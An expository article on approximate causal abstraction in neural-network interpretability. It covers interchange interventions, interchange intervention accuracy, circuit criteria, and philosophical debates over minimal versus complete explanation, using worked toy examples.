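# Approximate causal abstraction: judging how well a simple algorithm explains a neural network

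## Networks and algorithms as causal models

Approximate causal abstraction measures how well a simple algorithm describes what happens inside a neural network. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that studies the internal computations of trained networks. A researcher proposes an algorithm, states which part of the network corresponds to which step, overwrites those parts while the network is running, and checks whether the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts. In real networks, some answers usually don't match the predictions, so the test yields a score, and someone has to decide whether it is good enough.

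### Why the weights are not an explanation

A neural network computes its output in layers, starting from an input that is a list of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The results are the layer's activations, which become the input to the next layer. The last layer gives the output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change from one input to the next.

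Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an example small enough to check by hand, and the network here follows theirs. The input is two pairs of numbers, x₁ x₂ and x₃ x₄, each number 0 or 1. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. (Psychologists pose the same problem to children and chimpanzees, with pictures.) The network has two hidden layers of four units and a single output unit, and every negative result becomes zero:

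- The first hidden layer computes h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₂ − x₁, h₃ = x₃ − x₄ and h₄ = x₄ − x₃.
- The second hidden layer computes k₁ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄), k₂ = (h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂ and k₄ = h₃ + h₄.
- The output is y = k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄. Zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

These weights are simple enough for a patient reader to see how the network works: h₁ and h₂ are both zero exactly when the first pair matches. Trained networks don't have such simple weights. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) also consider a network that learned a version of the task from examples, and report that its weights give no insight into whether it compares the pairs one at a time.

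Anyone who has the weights of such a network can reproduce every step of its computation, yet we still call the network unexplained. A blog post from Stanford's AI laboratory describes this as a kind of paradox. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the extreme case of writing out a whole language model as one enormous mathematical function, which would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. People want to know whether a model treats all groups fairly or whether it is safe to deploy (both are the Stanford post's examples), and a list of multiplications is the wrong kind of answer to those questions.

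Looking only at the network's answers isn't enough either. In the toy task, an algorithm can get every answer right by comparing the pairs, by counting the ones and checking whether the total is even, or by comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. These methods agree on all sixteen possible inputs, so testing the network's answers can't show which of them, if any, describes the network.

### Causal models and interventions

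To compare a network with an algorithm, it helps to write both in the same form. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of others. The pair-comparing algorithm becomes a causal model with seven variables:

- A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ hold the inputs.
- B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ equals A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("yes") if B₁ equals B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

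An intervention holds one or more variables at chosen values, overriding their rules, and leaves every other rule unchanged. With the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs and the second matches, so B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1, and C is 0. If an intervention holds B₂ at 0, the second pair still matches, but B₂ no longer depends on it. C still follows its own rule and becomes 1, because B₁ and B₂ are now equal. The intervention makes explicit that the answer depends on the second pair through B₂, which an ordinary run leaves implicit.

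Like this algorithm, programs in general can be read as causal models, as the philosopher Thomas Icard argued in 2017. This includes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer. Its variables are the cells of its tape at each moment, and an intervention fixes a cell's contents so that the machine can't rewrite them.

The network is also a causal model. Its thirteen units are the variables, and the weighted sums are the rules. To intervene, a researcher stops the calculation partway, replaces some activations with other numbers, and lets the remaining layers run. Intervening would be the hard part in medicine or economics, where many of the relevant variables can't be observed, let alone set. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a network doesn't have this obstacle, because it is a closed system in which every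 variable can be measured and controlled. The difficulty is finding the regularities worth describing.

### What it means for an algorithm to abstract a network

The algorithm has seven variables. The network has thirteen, and they take fractional values. Comparing the two requires an alignment, which pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network and includes a map that translates values. In the toy case, each input of the algorithm is paired with one input of the network. B₁ is paired with h₁ and h₂ together, and the map gives 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ is paired with h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and C is paired with the output. The second hidden layer is not paired with any variable.

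Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that an alignment discards detail in only a few basic ways. It can leave out units (the second hidden layer), combine several units into one variable (h₁ with h₂), or merge many values into one (every positive output becomes "no"). The algorithm can also have far fewer connections than the network it describes.

Given an alignment, we can find the effect of an intervention on the network in two ways. We can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or we can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. If the algorithm is a faithful simplification, both methods give the same result. The table shows both for the input 1, 0, 0, 0.

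| Intervention on the network | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Network's result translated up (B₁, B₂, C) | Algorithm under the translated intervention (B₁, B₂, C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Set h₃, h₄ to 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Set h₃, h₄ to 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

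In the middle row, setting h₃ to 1 and h₄ to 0 puts the network in the state it would be in if the second pair differed. The output changes to "yes", just as C does when B₂ changes to 0.

The last row is a failure. Equal activations translate to "the second pair matches", so the algorithm gives "no", but the network gives "yes". However, no input could produce this state, because x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃ can't both be positive. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues handle such cases by leaving the translation undefined for internal values that the network never takes on any input, which rules out this intervention. The toy algorithm passes every test with that restriction and fails without it, even though the network and the pairing of variables to units stay the same, so the choice of which interventions to permit partly determines what the explanation has to get right.

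An algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of a network when every permitted intervention has matching effects in both. The effects must match on the intermediate variables as well as the answer, and a single mismatch breaks the relation. This is a reasonable requirement for a network with hand-picked weights. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers in practice aim for approximate causal abstraction, which allows a stated amount of mismatch.

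### Circuits

Many explanations in this field are circuits instead of algorithms. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher holds responsible for a particular behaviour on a stated set of inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and a circuit as a part of that graph. Researchers choose how large a component is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) mentions both single neurons and attention heads, which are much larger and carry information between words in a language model.

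*MechRL* (2026) describes the usual way to find a circuit, which is to choose a behaviour and a measure of how strongly the network shows it, decide what the components are, and then remove components for as long as the measure stays high. Suppose the phenomenon in the toy case covers only inputs whose second pair matches. Then h₃, h₄, k₂ and k₄ are always zero, and a circuit of x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂, k₁, k₃ and y gives every answer correctly. That circuit fails on the full set of inputs. Which components belong in a circuit therefore depends on the phenomenon the researcher first chooses to explain.

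A circuit also lists only places in the network and the connections between them. *MechRL* automates the search for circuits but leaves open what each component computes, which an algorithm would specify. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) connects circuits to algorithms by defining a circuit as a causal model whose output agrees with the network's on the task. Under that definition, every network has a circuit of every size, because a trivial model can always fit perfectly while explaining nothing. Agreement on the output is therefore very easy to achieve, and the interesting requirements concern the internal computation.

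### Where the idea came from

The requirement that an intervention have the same effect in the detailed model and the simpler one goes back to work on causal models in general. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system. For example, temperature and pressure summarise the motions of roughly 10²² molecules in a litre of gas. The summary works because heating the gas has the same effect whether one calculates it from the molecules or from the temperature.

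Total cholesterol is their example of a summary that doesn't work. It is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, and studies of total cholesterol reached contradictory conclusions. The variable combines quantities that behave differently under intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues call the relation between two levels an "exact transformation" when every intervention under consideration has the same effect at both levels.

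Exact transformation turned out to be too easy to satisfy. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) constructed pairs of unrelated models that each count as an exact transformation of the other, by allowing almost no interventions and choosing the probabilities to suit. They also objected that the translation of interventions could be chosen separately from the translation of values, so a convenient choice could hide real differences between the models. In their stricter definitions, the translation of values determines the translation of interventions. The version they expected to be most useful, constructive abstraction, groups low-level variables into clusters and assigns each cluster to one high-level variable, as the toy alignment does.

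Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) described an early application to a neural network in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Their network was a version of BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, and some contained "not", which reverses the direction of inference (dancing implies moving, but not moving implies not dancing). The proposed algorithm was a four-line program that works out how the two differing words are related, stores the result in its one internal variable, reverses it if "not" is present, and returns it.

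The researchers looked for that variable at 36 places in BERT, picked the most promising, and ran about seven million interchange interventions there. In each one, the network processed one example with the activations at that place taken from another example. The network and the algorithm agreed on every swap only within certain subsets of the 2,678 examples, the largest of which had 98 members. The researchers estimated that chance alone would almost never produce a subset larger than 20, so the agreement is very unlikely to be an accident. But the largest subset covers less than 4% of the data, though the search was quick and may have missed larger ones. The paper concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" the algorithm.

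Geiger, Richardson and Potts said their method was not yet formally grounded. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues grounded it by presenting interchange interventions as a test for constructive abstraction. The 2023 paper extended the theory to degrees of fit and to variables that a network spreads over many overlapping units.

### The judgement to make

As with the BERT result, anyone assessing such work has to judge a real but partial match between a network and the algorithm proposed to explain a phenomenon in it. The 2020 paper required exact agreement and narrowed the set of inputs until the algorithm met that standard. A researcher could instead have kept all the inputs and reported the share of interventions on which the network and algorithm gave the same output, a now common score called interchange intervention accuracy. With either method, someone must still decide whether the algorithm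 explains the network well enough.

People disagree about what "well enough" should mean because some want an explanation to be minimal, leaving out whatever hardly matters to the phenomenon, while others want it to be complete, including everything relevant. Scoring explanations by degree may end that dispute, or it may only move it to the choice of an acceptable score.

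## What minimal and complete explanations each demand

The dispute over whether explanations should be minimal or complete comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. From the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists argued that scientists in these fields explain something by describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what those parts do, and how they fit together. They have disagreed ever since, with their critics and with each other, about how much of the mechanism to describe.

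### Completeness

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver, a leading new mechanist, held that a good explanation in neuroscience describes "all and only" the parts, activities, properties and features of organisation that are relevant to the phenomenon. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes this standard.

Craver applied this strictly to the model of the electrical impulse in a nerve cell that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The model gives a role to channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but it doesn't specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver therefore counts the model as a "mechanism sketch" and not as a fully satisfactory explanation. For neural networks, *An Inner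 Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) similarly warns that researchers who accept an incomplete mechanism can think they understand a system when they don't, and can easily misjudge what its parts do.

Craver denies that more accurate detail always improves an explanation, a view that Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) attributed to mechanists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) sets a low minimum, requiring only that a model reveal something about the mechanism and not merely redescribe the phenomenon. The gas law can explain why a balloon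 popped when someone heated it with a hairdryer, but not why gases expand when heated, because it is a mathematical statement of that same fact. A trivial model with no inner structure fails in the same way.

Craver and David Kaplan (2020) give the most careful version of the completeness norm. Kohar's *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (2018) quotes the main definitions from their article, which first appeared online in 2018. On their account, an explanation always addresses why P happened rather than a contrasting P'. The "Salmon-complete" mechanism, named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is the set of all and only the factors constitutively relevant to P rather than P'. Other things being equal, a model that includes more of these factors has more explanatory force.

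"Constitutively relevant" means, roughly, that the factor is a working part of the system and that changing it could turn P into P'. How to make this precise is controversial. Under one popular test, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, changing the part must change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole must change the part.

The toy network shows that the relevant details depend on the contrast we want to explain. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0 its output is 0.01, which means "no". If we ask why the output is 0.01 rather than 0.02, the exact weight of 0.99 on k₃ is relevant, because a weight of 0.98 would have given 0.02. The difference between 0.99 and 0.98 is irrelevant if we ask why the answer is "no" rather than "yes", because the network would give the same answer with either weight. Craver and Kaplan would therefore include the exact weight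 only in an explanation of the first contrast.

The completeness norm, stated carefully, already forbids irrelevant detail because it includes the word "only." The remaining dispute is about which details are relevant, and whether a very small effect is enough to make a detail relevant.

Kohar objects that giving each contrast its own Salmon-complete mechanism produces too many mechanisms. We can ask why a car is travelling at 90 km/h rather than 88, rather than 80, or rather than standing still, and each question gets its own mechanism, even where two of the mechanisms probably consist of the same parts. Since there is no limit to the contrasts, one car has unlimited mechanisms. Scientists also don't work this way, because they use one model to answer many such questions. Kohar proposes keeping one mechanism for each broadly defined phenomenon and using the contrast only to select which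 parts of it go into a particular answer. This seems right, and it requires little change to the completeness norm.

A vertical version of the problem, in which relevance seems to continue down through ever lower levels, is harder to answer. The hippocampus, its cells and the molecules in those cells are all relevant to spatial memory, but nobody wants quarks in the explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists prefer an explanation of a gas in terms of moving molecules to one that mentions only pressure and temperature. They don't usually ask for the exact forces between the molecules, although variations in those forces would make some difference to how the gas behaves. So for the gas, a norm of completeness has to require the moving molecules but not the exact forces between them.

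Contrasts help only a little, since many small variations at the lowest level won't turn P into P' but large ones will. The philosopher James Woodward suggests another way to stop: once an explanation includes the temperature, the details of individual molecules may add almost nothing, so it can leave them out. That works only where a coarse variable makes the finer ones redundant, which someone has to show case by case. For a neural network, there are at least few levels to go through before reaching the individual weights and activations, but a full description at that level is the list of multiplications that nobody accepts as an explanation.

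### Minimality

Some mechanists think that leaving out details can improve an explanation. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that researchers often explain a system by its pattern of connections, ignoring what the connected parts are made of. Their example was network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in gene regulation. In one motif, a gene switches on a second, and a third switches on only when both are active. This arrangement can filter out brief signals, whichever molecules carry them. In a passage that Kohar quotes, Levy said that calling the Hodgkin–Huxley model a sketch exposed a gap in the mechanists' own outlook, which had no category for models that leave out details on purpose.

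In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens gave a procedure for applying the minimality norm. He starts with a full account of the physical influences on an event, written as premises that imply the event occurs. He then removes any premise that isn't needed for that conclusion, and weakens the others wherever the conclusion still follows. The remaining premises are the explanation. If the event is that a window shattered, this procedure removes almost every detail about the rock and the glass, because those details affect only how the window shattered.

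Applied to the toy network, Strevens's procedure arrives at the variables of the pair-comparing algorithm, starting from the network's low-level details. Suppose the event is the answer "no" on the input 1, 0, 0, 0. The procedure can weaken the premise that x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 to the premise that they differ, and the premise that x₃ and x₄ are both 0 to the premise that they match. The network's rules still guarantee "no", and the weaker premises contain exactly the information that B₁ and B₂ hold in the algorithm.

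Weakening must be limited, however, or "a rock hit it or a sonic boom did" would explain the broken window better than "a rock hit it". Strevens therefore requires that the processes an explanation groups together be close to one another at the level of fundamental physics. Critics find this requirement vague and doubt that scientists respect it. Ecologists, for example, apply one set of equations to a huge variety of predators and prey, and, as Angela Potochnik observes, they seem happy with explanations that Strevens has to call shallow.

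Batterman and Rice go further than Strevens, arguing that in some minimal models much of the explanation is the proof that the omitted details don't matter. For example, magnets and fluids are physically very different, yet they behave alike near certain critical temperatures. A mathematical technique called renormalisation accounts for this by showing that most of the physical detail makes no difference to that behaviour. Adding the details back would miss the point of the explanation. Researchers who simply leave components out of a circuit have no comparable explanation unless they also show why those components make no difference.

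*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* disputes that omission is a virtue. It divides an explanation into a base, which states the particular facts, and a link, which connects facts of that sort to the outcome. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and anybody's cough would have had the same effect. The best explanation mentions Bob in the base, because "Bob coughed" tells us more than "someone coughed", but leaves him out of the link, because "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" tells us more than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed".

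This diagnosis fits many of the standard examples well, and it suggests why abstraction suits algorithms. An algorithm proposed for a network consists almost entirely of links. For example, the rule for B₁ covers every input in which the first pair matches, which makes it more informative than a rule for one particular pair of numbers. But the diagnosis doesn't determine which variables the links should connect.

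### No agreed principle for choosing the parts

Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the mechanists have no principle for choosing them. Her example is a neuron, which releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation describes membranes, channels and charged particles. She sets three other models beside it:

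- One model runs through a side effect. The membrane vibrates slightly whenever signals arrive, so the model predicts the release from the vibration, which doesn't cause it.
- Another divides the neuron lengthwise into four chunks. Each chunk changes the state of the next, and the last one releases the signal.
- A third describes every atom.

An account of causation can rule out the side-effect model, which gets the causes wrong. The quarter-neuron model is harder to rule out, because everything in it is true. Mechanists reply that good explanations use real components, not arbitrary pieces, but Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons pass all the mechanists' tests for a real component. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with various instruments and can manipulate it to affect other things. The properties that matter are as stable as the neuron's own behaviour. Quarter-neurons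 also pass the test of influence in both directions, since stimulating any quarter can make the neuron release its signal, and exposing the neuron to signals changes the state of every quarter.

The atomic model raises what she calls the stop problem. Mechanists say that opening the black box improves an explanation, but many also say to stop one level down. They then need to explain why going down another level wouldn't improve it further. They could defer to whatever parts scientists in the field normally use, but then they would only be reporting what scientists do.

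She aims her charge at mechanists, but it applies to interpretability with little change. One could divide each layer of a network into four arbitrary blocks and truthfully describe how each block affects the next. The blocks would respond to interventions, and the description might predict the network's output perfectly. Ruling it out requires a criterion other than truth and predictive success. Years later, Siegel and Craver still list the right level for an explanation as an open question.

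### The same words in circuit research

Interpretability researchers adopted both norms, sometimes without the arguments for them. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the field's vocabulary, describes a narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability that requires a complete causal pathway from the network's input to its output. It also describes causal abstraction as the way to simplify that pathway.

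Circuit research made the norms measurable. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the model away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

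Their measure, F, is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the whole model, M, it was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". To find F for a circuit C, they knocked out every head outside it, replacing the head's activations with their average over similar sentences with other names. They then used three criteria, in which K is a set of components to knock out and the sign ∖ means "without":

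- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit alone should do about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. The circuit and the model should suffer alike when both lose the same parts.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other components in it for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each component should matter in at least some circumstances.

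The paper illustrates the need for completeness with an imaginary model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task. One circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, but if we knock it out, the other still does the task, so an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of the mechanism. The same example explains the odd form of the minimality criterion. Removing part of one circuit changes nothing while the other is working, so we can see that part's contribution only after we knock out the other circuit.

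GPT-2 has this sort of redundancy. Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backups that take over much of the copying when the usual heads are missing. The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. It did well on completeness when the researchers chose K at random, but a search for damaging choices found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as F for the whole model. The circuit therefore missed something important about how the model compensates when heads are removed.

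The backup heads illustrate the dispute. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 answered "Mary" on an ordinary run would lose little by leaving most of them out. Strevens would probably agree, since on his account a rock that arrives just after another has smashed the bottle plays no part in explaining the smash. But predicting what would happen after an intervention requires the backup heads. Wang and colleagues included them, so their "minimal" circuit is considerably larger than the smallest one that would do the task well.

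F is also a contrast in Craver and Kaplan's sense, since it compares the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". A component that makes the model produce a name rather than "the" may raise both scores equally and leave F unchanged. The circuit can omit that component and still be complete for this contrast.

But removing a component from a circuit differs from deleting a premise in Strevens's procedure, although both look like pruning. In the toy network, a researcher who prunes by permanently setting k₃ and k₄ to zero would drop both units, because all sixteen answers stay the same. But if both units are restored and k₄ is changed from 0 to 1 on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the answer flips from "no" to "yes". Since k₄ does take the value 1 whenever the second pair differs, it is relevant by the test of intervention. Strevens couldn't just leave it out either, because "no" doesn't follow from the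 other units if k₄ can take any value. He would need at least a weak premise, such as that k₃ and k₄ add up to no more than 1. A researcher who knocks out the units implicitly supplies such a premise by choosing their replacement values.

Recent work relies most on faithfulness and size. The pruning that *MechRL* automates tests faithfulness, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) scores faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Completeness as Wang and colleagues define it is harder to use, because the number of sets K doubles with each component added to the circuit, reaching about 67 million for 26 heads.

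Researchers have studied minimality more formally. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search for a small circuit are computationally intractable, even when an approximate answer would do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore distinguishes several grades of minimality. A circuit may be minimal because no single component can be removed, because no group of components can be removed, or because no smaller circuit exists at all. A circuit can meet the first standard but not the second if it has two components that cancel each other out, since removing either one ruins the answer while removing both does no harm. The paper also uses software that verifies networks mathematically to prove that a circuit agrees with an image-recognition network throughout a continuous region of inputs, whereas earlier methods only tested samples.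 Such proofs improve on heuristic pruning, but they apply only to the chosen region and components.

Even a provably minimal circuit may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour in small networks. It recommends that researchers explore stricter criteria based on causal abstraction and state the practical goals of their explanations.

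### Coverage, grain and error

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how much of the network an explanation accounts for (coverage), how coarse its variables are (grain), and how much its predictions may differ from what the network does (error).

Coverage, grain and error can vary separately, as the pair-comparing algorithm illustrates. It assigns variables to the first hidden layer and none to the second, so its coverage of the toy network is partial. It treats h₁ and h₂ as a single variable, which is a choice of grain. Its error is zero under the permitted interventions. We could add variables for k₁ to k₄, or describe h₁ and h₂ individually, without changing the error. If we instead kept all its variables but replaced the rule for C with "always yes", coverage and grain would stay the same, but the algorithm would be wrong on eight of the sixteen inputs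 even without interventions.

Michael Weisberg drew part of this distinction in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). He describes completeness as an ideal that guides modelling but that no one expects to reach. Its inclusion rule is to represent everything about the phenomenon and its causes, and its fidelity rule is to do so as precisely and accurately as possible. These rules correspond roughly to coverage and error, and Weisberg gives no separate rule for grain. Modellers can use the ideal to decide how to improve a model and to rank models that all fall short of it. Scientists can legitimately follow other ideals, such as including only the main causes. On this view, two researchers who want different amounts of detail may not be contradicting each other.

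| Who | Arguing mainly about | What they ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Craver and Kaplan | Coverage | Every factor relevant to the contrast, and no others |
| Critics with the vertical objection | Grain | A reason to stop at one level and not go lower |
| Levy and Bechtel | Grain | The pattern of connections, without the make-up of the parts |
| Strevens | Coverage and grain | The weakest premises that still guarantee the event |
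| Batterman and Rice | Grain | A demonstration that the finer details make no difference |
| Franklin-Hall | Grain | A principle that picks out the right parts and level |
| Weisberg | Coverage and error | Clarity about which ideal a model serves |
| Wang and colleagues | Coverage, with error measured | The heads that matter, at a grain fixed in advance |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | Coverage, with error strictly bounded | No removable components, and proven agreement over a region |

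Some of the opposing views are compatible. Craver and Kaplan want the explanation to include every relevant factor, and Levy and Bechtel want coarse variables. An algorithm with a few coarse variables can satisfy both if together they cover every relevant factor. Counting the algorithm's components doesn't show whether they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that a count of entities treats very complex ones and very simple ones alike. Twenty-six attention heads, for example, may contain more machinery than several thousand neurons.

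The remaining conflict is over parts whose effects are small or appear only after damage, like GPT-2's backup heads. A graded score can help with small effects. If an explanation is allowed a stated error rate, a researcher can drop a component whose omission adds less error than that, and the two sides can argue about what rate to allow. Interchange intervention accuracy is such a score, but it measures only error, after someone has chosen which parts of the network to explain and in how much detail. Craver and Kaplan also grade explanations, but by how many of the relevant details they include, so an explanation can improve on their scale without becoming more accurate. For example, the pair-comparing algorithm already scores 100% on the toy network, but someone who wants to know what the second hidden layer does will still find it incomplete.

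## Computing the score: interchange interventions and approximate abstraction

A network small enough to test completely shows how researchers calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and why a network that answers every input correctly can still score below 100%.

The network takes three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. It has one hidden unit, U, which is 1 when A and B are both 1 and C is 0, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if U or C is 1, and 0 otherwise. In symbols, U = A∧B∧¬C and the output is U∨C, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

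### Swapping and counting

A researcher who wants to test an explanation of this network goes through seven steps:

1. Fix the phenomenon, which here is the network's output on all eight possible inputs.
2. Write the algorithm. The obvious candidate has one internal variable, P = A∧B, and the output P∨C. P and U differ only on the input 1, 1, 1, where C alone makes the output 1, so the algorithm and the network agree on all eight inputs.
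3. Pair the algorithm's variables with parts of the network. The inputs and the output have obvious counterparts, and P goes with U. (In larger networks, a computer search often finds the pairing.)
4. Draw a base input and a source input. Suppose the base is 0, 1, 0 and the source is 1, 1, 1.
5. Swap. Run both models on the source and note that P is 1 and U is 0. Then run both on the base while holding P at 1 and U at 0.
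6. Compare the outputs. The algorithm gives 1∨0, which is 1. The network gives 0∨0, which is 0. They disagree.
7. Repeat with other bases and sources, count each agreement as 1 and each disagreement as 0, and take the average.

Eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs of base and source. The order matters, because with 1, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 0 as the source, both models output 1 and the test succeeds. The table groups the pairs by source and gives the algorithm's value first and the network's second.

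| Source | P, U on the source | Outputs when the base has C = 0 | Outputs when the base has C = 1 | Pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The six inputs where A or B is 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 48 of 48 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 8 of 8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 4 of 8 |

The network and the algorithm agree on 60 of the 64 pairs, so the IIA is 93.75%. In all four failures, the source is 1, 1, 1 and the base has C = 0.

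They fail because U doesn't quite mean "A and B are both 1". U is off whenever C is 1, even if A and B are both 1. This does no harm in an ordinary run, because C then makes the output 1 by itself. But the swap moves a 0 from a source where C was 1 to a base where C is 0, and nothing else in the base makes the output 1. Testing the network's ordinary answers can't reveal this, since all eight are right.

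Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the score. For one variable P, paired with a part U of the network, and n possible inputs, it is:

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ κ(N(b, U ← U(s))) = H(b, P ← P(s)) ]

The sums run over all bases b and all sources s. N(b, U ← U(s)) is the network's output on b when U is set to its value on s, and H(b, P ← P(s)) is the algorithm's output on b when P is set to its value on s. The function κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the two sides are the same and 0 if they aren't.

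The translation κ can hide large changes in the network's output. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each possible answer, and κ may keep only the most probable one. A swap that cuts the network's confidence in the predicted answer from 99% to 51% then still counts as full agreement. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating an algorithm's variables in a network, lets the standard of agreement depend on the task.

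If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Pairs of different inputs test the network's internal workings. In the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues go through a pair-matching network whose input is four shapes, each one of three kinds. It has 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source. Swapping both internal variables at once, each from its own source, takes 531,441 tests. Larger networks have far too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers usually test a random sample.

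### Algorithms with several internal variables

The formula covers one internal variable. When an algorithm has more than one, different researchers combine the results in different ways.

The example in the 2022 paper shows how much this can matter. A network computes "p and q" with two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Suppose the base has p = 0 and q = 1, the source has p = 1 and q = 0, and we replace the algorithm's p variable and the network's h₁ with their values from the source. The algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it answers "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and answers "false". When p and q are both 1 in the same input, each unit also gets 0.05 from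 the other variable, and the sum is more than 1 only with both of these contributions. The swap removes them.

With sixteen pairs of base and source and two variables to swap, there are 32 tests. Six fail, so Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 81.25%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a pair as a success only if the network and the algorithm agree for every internal variable. The six failures are in six different pairs, so by that rule the same network scores ten out of sixteen, or 62.5%. A reported IIA is therefore hard to interpret or compare with another unless the researchers also state how they counted.

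(The 2022 paper was mainly about training. A single training step on one failed swap changed the weights slightly and raised the network's IIA to 100%, without changing any of its ordinary answers.)

### The largest mismatch

The theory of partial fit is older than the score. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, started from the observation that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Their running example is El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. The high-level model, built in 2016 by Krzysztof Chalupka, Eberhardt and colleagues, has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to what people call El Niño, but the model's predictions were only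 roughly right.

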